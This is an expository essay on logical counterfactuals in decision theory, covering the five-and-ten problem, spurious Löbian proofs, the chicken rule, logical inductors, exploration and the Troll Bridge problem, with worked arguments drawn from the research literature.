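### The five-and-ten problem

An agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, world() returns whatever number agent() returns. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form

(agent() = 5 → world() = x) and (agent() = 10 → world() = y),

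where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One would expect the search to fail, since the $10 really is worth more.

Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0, according to which taking the $10 yields nothing.

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Then the agent's search finds a proof with x greater than y, so the agent takes the $5.
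3. So world() returns 5, and the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P has a false if-part and is also true.
5. So if PA proves P, P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only logic and the code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out itself. PA therefore proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid if the search is long enough to find the proof. (Strictly, a search with a time limit needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.) The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 would bring it nothing, a claim that is true only because it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since a long search lets the agent find the proof.

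People also make odd predictions about actions they know they won't take. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who thinks, "I'd have to be blind" to take the $5. This does no harm, because the person still expects the $5 to turn out worse and takes the $10. The program, however, has its absurd belief about the better option, so it never takes that option and never finds out that the belief is false.

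The trap depends on how the agent searches. Line 2 assumes that the agent will find and act on any proof of P. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, points out that an agent can't always infer this about itself, since otherwise it could use the same argument to prove that it takes the $10. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT.) Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that their agent needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. If it instead acted on the shortest proof about what the two actions yield, it would take the $10, because the straightforward proof is only a few lines long.

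However, a spurious proof can be shorter than an honest one. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that asks another program for a proof that some action is best, and acts on any valid proof it receives. The other program looks only for a proof that the $5 is best. If such a proof exists, the agent receives it and takes the $5, which makes the claim true, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists. If world() carries out a long computation before paying out the $10, an honest proof has to follow that computation, but the spurious one can ignore it and stays about the same length. An agent that looks at short proofs first could then find the spurious proof first, without anyone intending it.

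### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov summarised his proposed remedy as "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action, and if so, takes that action at once. This is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

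Suppose an agent with this rule faces the two bills, and PA proves that taking the $10 yields $0. PA also proves, from the code of world(), that taking the $10 yields $10. PA therefore proves that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule then makes the agent take the $10, so PA has proved something false. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, this can't happen, so there is no such spurious proof. The Löb argument fails at line 2, because a proof of P would no longer make the agent take the $5.

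If PA is sound, the agent never uses the rule. The rule works by preventing PA from proving which action the agent will take. We can work out that the agent takes the $10, but our reasoning assumes that PA is sound, which PA cannot prove.

A program can't simply check every possible proof before it acts, because there are infinitely many. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), Slepnev gives the agent an oracle for the halting problem. To find out whether PA proves a statement, the agent asks whether a search for a proof would ever stop. It then follows three steps:

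1. If PA proves that agent() ≠ a for some action a, return a.
2. For each action a, find a value u such that PA proves "if agent() = a, then world() = u". If some action has no such value, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest value.

In Newcomb's problem, PA proves that one box yields $1,000,000 and that two boxes yield $1,000. If PA also proved that one box yields $42, it would also prove that the agent doesn't take one box. Step 1 would then make the agent take one box, which is impossible if PA is sound. So the agent can find only the two correct values, and it takes one box. Slepnev adds in the comments that the predictor's code need not look like the agent's, as long as PA can prove that the whole program is equivalent to the original. More generally, if PA proves a value for every action, the agent takes the action with the highest value.

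Soares and Fallenstein's proof-search attempt gets a similar result by searching for proofs in a particular order. Their procedure goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in turn and returns the first one that PA proves leads to that outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, it starts with the outcome worth 3. Neither action provably leads there, since the other program will do the same thing. It then moves on to 2, finds a proof that cooperating leads to 2, and cooperates.

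The order matters because if PA proved that the procedure wouldn't take some action, PA would also prove that this action leads to the best outcome. The procedure would then have to take either that action, contradicting the proof, or another action that PA had shown to give the best outcome. In the second case, the agent does get the best outcome, because it actually takes that action.

Benson-Tilsen shows that something like this is unavoidable for a simple kind of agent, which asks the oracle about possible payoffs in an order it knows and records the first payoff it can prove for each action. With the two bills, suppose the agent first asks whether the $5 yields 5, and the answer is yes. Its first question about the $10 is whether that bill yields 0. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, then PA proves that the $10 yields 0, so the agent records 0 and takes the $5. A proof that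 the agent won't take the $10 would therefore make it not take the $10, and by Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. If the agent's first question about the $10 had been whether it yields 10, the answer would have been yes, and the agent would have taken the $10.

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents of this kind, a search order guarantees the best available payoff only if it begins, for every action, with the highest payoff that any world could give. If there is no highest payoff, the agent must begin with a made-up payoff that is higher than all the others. An action that the agent has proved it won't take then appears to give this top payoff, so the agent would take it, which has the same effect as the chicken rule.

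Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unsatisfactory, because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own code.

The rule also doesn't help when PA can't prove what an action leads to. Soares and Fallenstein note that this may happen if the world involves chance or contains other agents that are searching for proofs about this one. Even when the agent can prove what each action yields, it may do poorly. They describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a human and the agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows the agent is very good at predicting people, so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. Its proofs are correct, but it earns less because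 it can predict the human.

### Trusting the shorter proof

The chicken rule removes spurious proofs by limiting what an agent can prove about itself. Another approach allows these proofs but gives them less weight. If PA proves both "if A, then B" and "if A, then not B", then A must be false, and at least one of the two proofs may depend on A being false. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that when one of these statements has a much shorter proof than the other, its conclusion (B or not B) would have held if A had been true.

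The supposition that VP = VNP shows why this looked promising. "If VP = VNP, there is a quick way to compute the permanent" has a short proof from the supposition, because the permanent belongs to VNP. "If VP = VNP, there is no quick way to compute the permanent" also has a proof, now that mathematicians know that the classes differ, but it is longer because it must first refute the supposition by showing why they differ. The same often holds for an agent's actions. A few lines of world() may be enough to prove what taking the $5 yields, whereas a proof that the agent won't take the $5 may have to follow its entire search.

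A commenter on Slepnev's 2011 post suggested a similar test. Slepnev replied that one could tamper with the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so set up new traps using Löb's theorem. Sam Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* showed that Garrabrant's conjecture is false.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the idea by adding the supposition to the axioms, along with other facts we want to keep, such as the consistency of PA. The resulting axioms may contradict one another and so prove both a statement and its negation. The score is near 1 if the statement's shortest proof is much shorter than its negation's, and near 0 if that proof is much longer. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version as well.

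The scores also depend on how quickly the axioms lead to a contradiction. If reaching one takes many steps, as it presumably does when we suppose that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, scores can come close to 0 or 1. If it takes only a few, every statement has a fairly short proof, and the scores stay nearer the middle. This seems reasonable for a blatant falsehood, but less so for the early, informal version of set theory, which the post mentions. Mathematicians had reasoned mostly coherently with its axioms before Bertrand Russell found a short contradiction in them, and the scores don't capture this. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof lengths into a variant of logical induction, which required replacing ordinary probabilities with a more general kind of score.

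### Programs that don't play chicken

Soares and Fallenstein also consider applying their procedure to a program other than itself. The actions High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. PA easily proves that the program doesn't return Med, and so proves that if it returned Med, the payoff would be 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it therefore picks Med as the program's best action. The procedure avoids this mistake about its own actions only because PA can't prove which ones it won't take.

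A program that always returns Low may have no options. In their longer paper, Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a program must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify. But the difficulty also arises with agents. Slepnev warned in 2010 that his method explains only counterfactuals about oneself, and that an agent that used it to reason about a different agent would "fail miserably".

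The function f is another program that doesn't play chicken. PA can prove in a few lines that f(3) is not 10, so it also proves every material conditional that begins "if f(3) = 10", and we can't learn from them what the bill would have been. Comparing the lengths of their proofs hardly helps, because the refutation is so short. The same kind of reasoning would give a more useful answer only if it were done by someone who doesn't yet know what f(3) is.

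## What happens when a predictor is conditioned on a false computational result?

Suppose the billing code now calls a long program g instead of f. A predictor, which could be a person or another program, has read enough of g to know that g(3) is either 5 or 10. It hasn't run g, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. The later code multiplies the answer by a price of $4. The predictor is 98% sure that it has understood this part, whichever answer g returns, so it gives "g(3) = 10 and the bill is $40" a probability of 0.49. Conditioning works well here:

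P(the bill is $40 | g(3) = 10) = 0.49 / 0.5 = 0.98.

The predictor then computes g(3) and gets 5. So g(3) could never have been 10, and conditioning on g(3) = 10 worked only because the predictor had not yet ruled out that result. It is much harder to ask what would happen if g(3) were 10 after the predictor has computed the answer.

Before running g, the predictor was logically uncertain. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. We may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss we didn't see. Or, with logical uncertainty, we may know the input and the algorithm but not have had time to work out the answer, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even.

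Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the logical consequences of what one is certain of, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit. A reasoner with limited time needs probabilities that follow weaker rules.

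### Logical inductors

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share of a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 0.3. Each day, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a program that computes its trades from the prices so far, and its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days.

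For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears on the list, every new share brings a profit of 50 cents. The trader's gains are unlimited, but it never risked more than it had spent before the proof appeared. A trader "exploits" the market if its possible gains are unlimited but its possible losses are limited. An outcome counts as possible if the statements proved so far don't rule it out. A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit.

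Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can generate prices like this. Each day it combines a growing collection of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders are required to change their orders smoothly as prices change. Otherwise there could be no stable price for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", because a trader could buy it whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell it at any other price.

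A logical inductor learns patterns long before anyone can prove the individual cases. Suppose a very slow program always returns 0, 1 or 2, although there is no general proof of this. For large n, the inductor's probability that the program returns one of those three numbers on input n is close to 1 by day n, even if the program would take far longer to run. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to each distant digit being a 7.

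These guarantees apply only in the long run, so they tell us little about an inductor's answer to any single question on any single day. Someone could replace all of an inductor's prices on day 23 with nonsense, and it would still meet the definition of a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their algorithm as impractical, since it is very slow and no program can calculate how long it will take to get a given answer right.

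### A result with probability zero

Once the predictor is certain that g(3) is 5, conditioning on g(3) = 10 gives 0/0, as it did for the agent that was certain it would not take the $5.

One option is to stipulate an answer. Garrabrant and colleagues set the conditional probability to 1 whenever the condition has probability 0, mainly because this makes their theorems easier to state. They mention that the principle of explosion could justify this choice. Their definition is a probabilistic version of vacuism. It implies that if g(3) had been 10, the bill would certainly have doubled and would certainly have halved.

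"Logical Induction" proves that conditioning a logical inductor on a statement gives a logical inductor for the original axioms with that statement added. If the statement contradicts the axioms, as "g(3) = 10" does, the theorem doesn't constrain the prices, so it gives no assurance that the inductor will work out the statement's consequences. The list of proved statements will eventually include "g(3) ≠ 10", which together with the supposition rules out every possibility. From then on, there are no outcomes in which a trader could make a profit, so no trader can exploit the market, and any prices would satisfy the definition of a logical inductor.

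Garrabrant and colleagues list counterlogical questions among the problems they leave open. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false would have mentioned elliptic curves that lack a property called modularity. Now that the theorem has been proved, we can also answer that 1 would equal 2, because everything follows from a contradiction. The first answer seems better, and they expect a logical inductor to give similar answers while the proof is still a long way off. However, they have no theorem guaranteeing this, and the inductor's probability that Fermat's Last Theorem is false eventually goes to 0.

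Conditioning on a false result means dividing by its probability, which magnifies errors as that probability approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of an inductor that has not yet learned that "A and B" can't be more probable than A. On day 17 it gives "A and B" a probability of 12% and A a probability of 1%, so the probability of B given A would be 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap such figures at 100%.

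### A result with a small probability

A false result with a small probability causes the same trouble as the unlikely action that led an agent to conclude that cosmic rays had damaged it. A careful predictor might remain slightly unsure that f(3) is 5, because it could have made a mistake. Suppose it gives f(3) = 10 a probability of 0.001, divided among three explanations as follows. (The figures are invented.)

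| How f(3) could be 10 | Probability before conditioning | Probability given f(3) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's calculation was faulty | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| The calculation was sound, but someone gave the predictor the wrong code for f | 0.00009 | 0.09 |
| The calculation was sound and the code is x + 2, but 3 + 2 is 10 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |

Conditioning on f(3) being 10 divides each probability by the total, so the probability the predictor assigns to its own malfunction becomes 0.0009 / 0.001 = 0.9.

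This affects everything else it predicts. Suppose the shop also uses the predictor to check its bills. If the predictor is faulty, there is an 80% chance that the shop will notice and cancel the day's bills. Otherwise the chance is 1%. Given f(3) = 10, the probability that the shop cancels the bill is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.721.

So according to the predictor, if f(3) had been 10, the customer would probably have paid nothing. This is a reasonable forecast of what would happen if someone found out that f(3) really was 10. But the question was what the bill would have been if f had returned 10 and everything else had worked normally.

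A more reliable predictor would have the same problem. If the probability of a faulty calculation were a hundred times smaller, the total probability of f(3) = 10 would be 0.000109, and given f(3) = 10, the predictor would be about 83% sure that it had the wrong code. Conditioning favours whichever explanation was most probable beforehand. The scenario we asked about, in which the same code returns a different output on the same input, is the one a good reasoner considers least likely.

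Taylor's *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* explores a theory in which an agent that supposes it took a different action concludes that its source code must have been different. It therefore also concludes that something earlier was different, such as the initial state of the universe or a random event. This avoids contradiction, but only by making the supposition about a different program.

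### Actions that are never taken

The next failure doesn't depend on calculation errors. Scott Garrabrant considered an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem every day and uses a logical inductor to predict the results. Its payoff is a tenth of the amount it takes, so 0.5 for the $5 and 1 for the $10. Each day, it calculates its expected payoff conditional on taking each bill. It takes the $5 if the $5 has the higher expected payoff, and otherwise takes the $10.

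Garrabrant showed that the inductor need not learn which bill is worth more, because there is a logical inductor for which the agent settles on taking the $5. His construction uses a trader that starts with most of the money in the market and makes conditional bets, which are void if the condition turns out to be false.

A trader can build such bets from ordinary shares. Suppose a share of "the agent takes the $10" costs 2 cents, and a share of "the agent takes the $10 and its payoff is 1" costs 1 cent. These prices imply a probability of 0.5 that the agent's payoff is 1, given that it takes the $10. A trader who thinks this is too high can sell one share of the second statement and buy half a share of the first, at no net cost. If the agent takes the $5, both statements are false and nobody owes anything. If the agent takes the $10 and its payoff is 1, the trader owes $1 and receives 50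 cents.

Each day, the rich trader bets that the payoff will be 0.5 if the agent takes the $5, and about 0 if it takes the $10. The trader has enough money to move the inductor's expectations to these values. The agent then takes the $5, so the first bet is accurate and the second is void. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders may know that the $10 is worth more, but they can't afford to move the price, and their bets on the $10 are void too, so they never profit from being right.

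The effect is the same as that of a spurious proof, but it doesn't require Löb's theorem, or any proof about the agent.

The result shows only that some logical inductors mislead the agent. Researchers often study the worst case because it is hard to predict how the traders in an inductor will interact. One fix for this example is to require the inductor to give probability 1 to everything already proved and to obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not". It would then predict a payoff of 1 for taking the $10 as soon as the proof appeared. The fix doesn't help when the agent can't prove what an action leads to and has to learn from experience, which is the situation inductors are meant for.

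Some decision theorists still defend conditioning. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that if an agent's expectations about an action differ from its conditional expectations, the agent is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The post concludes that EDT is right to use conditional expectations, but it considers the Troll Bridge problem, in which conditioning leads to silly choices, a serious worry. But the agent that keeps taking the $5 already uses its conditional expectations. They are wrong about the $10, and bets can't correct them if the agent never takes the $10.

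### Do impossible suppositions break the rules of probability?

Expected-utility calculations also need the numbers to be probabilities. Schwarz doubts that they still are after an agent has supposed something mathematically impossible. Presumably the agent remains certain of elementary facts such as the axioms of arithmetic, but some of these facts imply that the supposition is false. An agent that is certain of both the supposition and the axioms breaks the rules of probability, either by also being certain that the supposition is false or by being less than certain of something that follows from what it is certain of.

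The supposition gives f(3) = 10 a probability of 1, but the code and the axioms give f(3) = 5 a probability of 1 too. At a price of $4, a bill of $40 and a bill of $20 therefore each have probability 1. Multiplying each amount by its probability and adding the results gives an expected bill of $60, which is more than either amount.

Schwarz points out that this matters for the foundations of FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim they can adapt a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce proved for CDT. Such theorems show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, it acts as though it were maximising expected utility. Joyce's theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities still obey the usual rules after it supposes something.

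Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, replies that the objection confuses two uses of words like "not". An agent that imagines A and not-A are both true gives each a probability of 1, although the rules of probability require the two probabilities to add up to 1. But those rules use "not" in the sense meant by the theorist describing the agent, and the agent may use the word differently in its supposition.

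For example, an intuitionistic logician does not accept that every statement is either true or not true, so her probability for "A or not-A" may be below 1 when "not" has the meaning she gives it. A theorist who uses classical logic can still assign probability 1 to A being either true or not true in any situation she considers. Similarly, the agent's sentence "A and not-A" can have probability 1 while the theorist assigns probability 0 to A being both true and not true, and the theorist's probabilities still obey all the rules of probability.

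On this view, the agent's sentences "f(3) = 5" and "f(3) = 10" could both have probability 1 because both are true under some unusual interpretation. Their probabilities would then add up to 2, which is no more of a problem than being certain both that it is cold and that it is raining.

This answers the claim that no probability function could represent such an agent, but it doesn't determine what the agent should expect. To calculate an expected bill, we need a single amount for each situation. If an interpretation makes both "the bill is $20" and "the bill is $40" true, we still have to choose one amount. Kocurek admits that the theory is incomplete, because only some interpretations are reasonable, and context determines which ones.

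We could instead let the agent become less certain of arithmetic, so that its probabilities obey the rules without any reinterpretation. It would then have to decide which parts of arithmetic to doubt. Schwarz warns that if the agent is no longer sure whether 0 = 1, "all bets are off".

Logical inductors also break the rules of probability, as the figure of 1,200% shows. A limited reasoner can hardly avoid this, so it is not a decisive objection in itself. But an inductor's unconditional probabilities come to obey the rules as it learns more. Thinking longer about an impossible supposition makes the conflict worse, because the reasoner finds more consequences that contradict the supposition.

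### Exploration

The usual repair for untested beliefs is exploration. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether the inductor gives any action a probability below some small number ε, and if so, takes that action. This is the chicken rule with confident belief in place of proof. An agent with the chicken rule never has to act on it if its axioms are sound, whereas an exploring agent does take actions that look worse.

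The inductor can't foresee when this will happen. For example, a program might go left whenever the inductor gives "left" a probability below 0.5, and right otherwise. If the inductor kept giving "left" a probability of 0.6, the program would go right every time, and a trader could make unlimited profits by betting on "right". The probability therefore settles at 0.5, and the program's choices look like coin tosses even though it is deterministic. Replacing 0.5 with ε produces an action that looks random and happens about ε of the time.

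With exploration, the agent sometimes takes the $10, so the rich trader's bets about the $10 are no longer void and the trader loses money. The inductor learns the true payoffs, and the agent eventually takes the $10 on all but at most a fraction ε of days. The cost of exploration depends on the other actions. If one of them destroys $1,000,000 and the agent chooses that action on one day in a hundred, the average cost is $10,000 a day.

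If the agent explores less over time on a fixed schedule, such as setting ε to 1/n on day n, traders can exploit it. Suppose the inductor is still wrong about the $10. On days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, a trader buys a share of "the agent takes the $10" at just over 1/n, which keeps the price too high to trigger exploration. The agent takes the $5 on all those days and the trader loses the price of every share, but its total loss is only slightly more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1. The agent never tests its belief about the $10 on those days. To prevent this, it has to explore infinitely often within every easily described set of days, which it can do while exploring on a shrinking proportion of days overall.

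People rarely need to explore to know that $10 is more than $5. They assume that the world follows simple rules and apply what they learned elsewhere. A logical inductor can learn such rules too, but nothing guarantees that they hold for actions nobody has tried.

### When random acts mislead

Exploration shows what happens when the agent takes an action at random, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action deliberately. Garrabrant illustrated this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent's own inductor is the predictor. The agent scores 5 points for taking the $5 or 10 points for taking the $10, plus 100 times the probability the inductor assigned to the agent taking the $5.

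| | Agent takes the $5 | Agent takes the $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inductor is 99% sure of the $5 | 104 | 109 |
| Inductor is 1% sure of the $5 | 6 | 11 |

An agent that almost always took the $5 would usually score 104. But the inductor can't predict which days the agent will explore, so a random action never changes the prediction. Whatever the prediction, the agent finds through exploration that taking the $10 scores 5 points more. The agent learns to take the $10 almost every day, the inductor learns to expect this, and the agent's score falls to 11.

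The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar ability that tries to copy the agent's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 2. When the agent randomly defects, the opponent doesn't predict this and still cooperates, so the agent gets 3. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and each gets 1.

Exploration works in the version of Newcomb's problem above if the predictor can foresee even random acts. Taking the $5 at random then scores 105, because the predictor foresaw it, while taking the $10 scores 10, so the agent learns to take the $5. In other problems, such a predictor can mislead the agent. In XOR blackmail, the homeowner gets a letter only if she has termites or will pay, but not both. Suppose she judges paying by what happened when she received the letter and then paid or refused at random. She had termites every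 time she refused and never when she paid, so she concludes that paying is worth it, although it has no effect on termites. In a medical trial, choosing treatments at random removes any connection between the treatment and how ill the patients already were. Here, her random choice is still connected to whether she has termites, because the predictor takes that choice into account when deciding whether to send the letter.

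Exploration can also prevent a good outcome. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and a perfect predictor fills box B only if the agent will take just that box on seeing it full. Each time the agent sees box B full, it takes only that box, so the inductor assigns a higher probability to its doing so again. Once the probability of taking both boxes falls below ε, the exploration rule makes the agent take both. The predictor predicts this and leaves box B empty, so the agent sees it full only a limited number of times.

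Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related result in 2021 about value-based reinforcement learning. In this method, a program estimates the value of each action from past rewards and prefers actions with high estimates. If such a program settles on a policy, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that it chooses only actions that are best given that the program has this policy. In a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor responds to the program's policy rather than its particular act, box B is very probably full if the policy is to take one box, so taking both would bring $1,000 more. The one-box policy is therefore not ratifiable, and the program can't settle on it, however much money it would make.

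### Training an inductor to predict counterfactuals

Another repair is to stop conditioning on the action and treat it as an input. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, proposes giving every trader a possible action each day, along with the date. ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor.) The procedure is:

1. For each action, ask the traders what they would buy and sell if the agent took it, and work out a separate set of prices from their answers.
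2. Use each set of prices to calculate the expected payoff of its action.
3. Take the action with the highest expected payoff.
4. Reward or penalise the traders only for the predictions they made about that action.

For the two bills, the inductor would have one set of prices for taking the $5 and another for taking the $10. This avoids dividing by the probability of an action, so an action the agent is certain not to take no longer leads to 0/0. The prices for the actions the agent actually takes also satisfy a version of the logical induction criterion in which the traders know what those actions are.

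But the traders receive no feedback on the other prices. A trader that predicts a payoff of 0.5 for the $5 and 0 for the $10 is right about the $5 every day, and its prediction about the $10 is never tested. Benson-Tilsen says the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals" and offers it as a baseline for other proposals.

Exploration would provide the missing feedback, but the traders would then learn what happens when the agent takes the $10 at random. Accidents could also mislead them. If the agent had only ever taken the $10 when its circuits were damaged, a trader that predicted damage whenever its input was "take the $10" would have been right every time. Making the action an input removes the division by zero, but the traders still learn from the same history.

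Kocurek also suggests that artificial agents might use ordinary machine learning to find out which ways of ranking impossible worlds, or which dependency graphs, earn them the most utility in typical situations. This would test each ranking by the success of the choices it leads to, without checking what it implies about any particular untaken action. A ranking could be badly wrong about what would happen if the agent took the $5 and still get a perfect score, as long as it always favoured the $10.

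## Why can an agent that trusts its own proofs reject a safe action?

The chicken rule and exploration stop an agent from rejecting an action it has never tried, because they make it take that action under certain conditions. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which those conditions give the agent a reason to reject the action. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents the problem as a story in which an agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent gets 0 for staying, 10 for crossing if the bridge holds, and −10 for crossing if it blows up.

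In the simplest version, the troll acts only if PA, the system the agent uses for its proofs, is inconsistent:

```
def world():
    if agent() == "cross":
        return -10 if PA_is_inconsistent() else 10
    return 0

def agent():
    if PA_proves("if agent() = cross, then world() = 10"):
        return "cross"
    return "stay"
```

Both programs can query an oracle about what PA proves. This agent is slightly simpler than Demski's, and it has the chicken rule built in, because if PA proved that the agent doesn't cross, PA would also prove the material conditional "if the agent crosses, it gets 10", and the agent would cross.

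Mathematicians almost universally believe that PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe. Yet the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, a statement we'll call C. This is surprising because PA can't prove its own consistency, so we might expect the agent to find no proof about crossing either way.

1. Suppose PA proves C.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. PA then proves that crossing yields both −10 and 10, and so proves that the agent doesn't cross.
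4. But PA can also check that the agent's search succeeded, and so prove that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. Lines 2 to 5 show that if PA proves C, then C is true.
7. PA can follow this reasoning itself, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

If PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent stays and gets 0. (A commenter noticed that Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, which is not valid in general. The order above avoids the problem by dropping both assumptions first.)

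Demski doesn't object to the agent's decision to stay, which is reasonable because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that this bridge is safe. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up looks wrong, because the agent is reasoning as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

Demski compares this to the smoking lesion, where a follower of EDT gives up smoking because smoking would be a sign of disease. In Troll Bridge, crossing would be a sign of inconsistent logic. Critics of the smoking lesion usually object that it's hard to see how a real follower of EDT could end up in it. Demski has never been satisfied with its set-up and calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion".

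### Refusing a tiny risk

Staying is harder to justify for an agent that weighs risks. Suppose the agent now assigns probabilities, and gives probability 0 to anything PA can refute. Under its chicken rule, it crosses if it gives crossing probability 0, and stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

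The proof is much the same. Suppose PA proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses. The agent was certain of getting −10, so it can't have crossed for the higher expected payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing yields −10, so the agent stays.

The size of the loss makes no difference, because the proof uses only the fact that −10 is less than 0. Demski points out that the agent would still refuse if the payoff for an explosion were −0.000001. Crossing would then be worthwhile even if the bridge had only a one in five million chance of holding. The agent never makes this calculation, because it has already proved that the bridge won't hold.

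One commenter objected that an agent with a sensible way of handling logical uncertainty would cross, because it would be confident but not certain that its logic is consistent. Demski replied that such an agent still believes what it proves. It may start out 99% sure that the bridge will hold, but that probability drops to 0 when it finds the proof. The agent only needs to find this one short proof, not know every consequence of its axioms.

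The result depends little on the details of the agent's code. If the agent crossed whenever there was a tie, the original proof would fail, but Demski repairs it by having the troll also punish crossing because of a tie. The troll's rule therefore has to match the agent's design, which some commenters considered unfair. Demski's standard is that a reason for crossing counts as dumb only if people who favour the agent's decision theory would agree that it is.

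### Crossing safely until the proof turns up

In the version for learning agents, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses as part of its random exploration, or if PA is inconsistent. *Troll Bridge* reports, without giving the derivation, that an exploring agent with a logical inductor may cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 on each crossing, before it finds the proof and stops, despite having seen the bridge hold many times.

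The agent's record of safe crossings can't outweigh a proof, since the agent gives the proof's conclusion a probability close to 1. New evidence doesn't help either, because once the agent stops choosing to cross, it crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time.

An agent that responds to proofs less strictly might cross the bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski accepts this but finds it unsatisfying. An agent has good reason to bring its beliefs closer to what it can prove, because doing so makes it harder to exploit through bets. If the agent crosses because its reasoning is loose, improving that reasoning will make its decisions worse.

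Whether a program that learns from rewards without logical reasoning crosses the bridge can depend on its initial expectations. If the troll punishes exploration, an initially pessimistic program may never learn to cross, because the bridge blows up every time it tries. An initially optimistic program crosses from the start and keeps being rewarded. Demski sees nothing wrong with how either program responds to its experience. In the original Troll Bridge problem, the agent refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

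### How it refuted the proof-length conjecture

Eisenstat first stated the problem in a version with no troll or bridge, as a counterexample to a conjecture of Garrabrant's. The conjecture was that when two conditionals conflict, the one with the much shorter proof describes what would have happened.

In *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it yields 10. As with the bridge, PA proves that action 1 yields 0. It has no proof that action 1 yields 10, so the agent takes action 2. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and PA would have been inconsistent. Eisenstat's intuition, which most people would probably share, is that the agent would have got 10 and PA would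 have been consistent.

Eisenstat also gives a version in which both proofs exist, but the agent looks only at proofs up to some length n. PA can now prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 10. The proof traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2, which makes the conditional trivially true. This proof has to be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, so for large n that proof is far shorter.

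*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* handles this example by revising the conjecture to include the consistency of PA among the facts held fixed. A proof from the code that action 1 yields 10 then takes only a few lines, while a proof that it yields 0 must use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Eisenstat later refuted the revised conjecture too.

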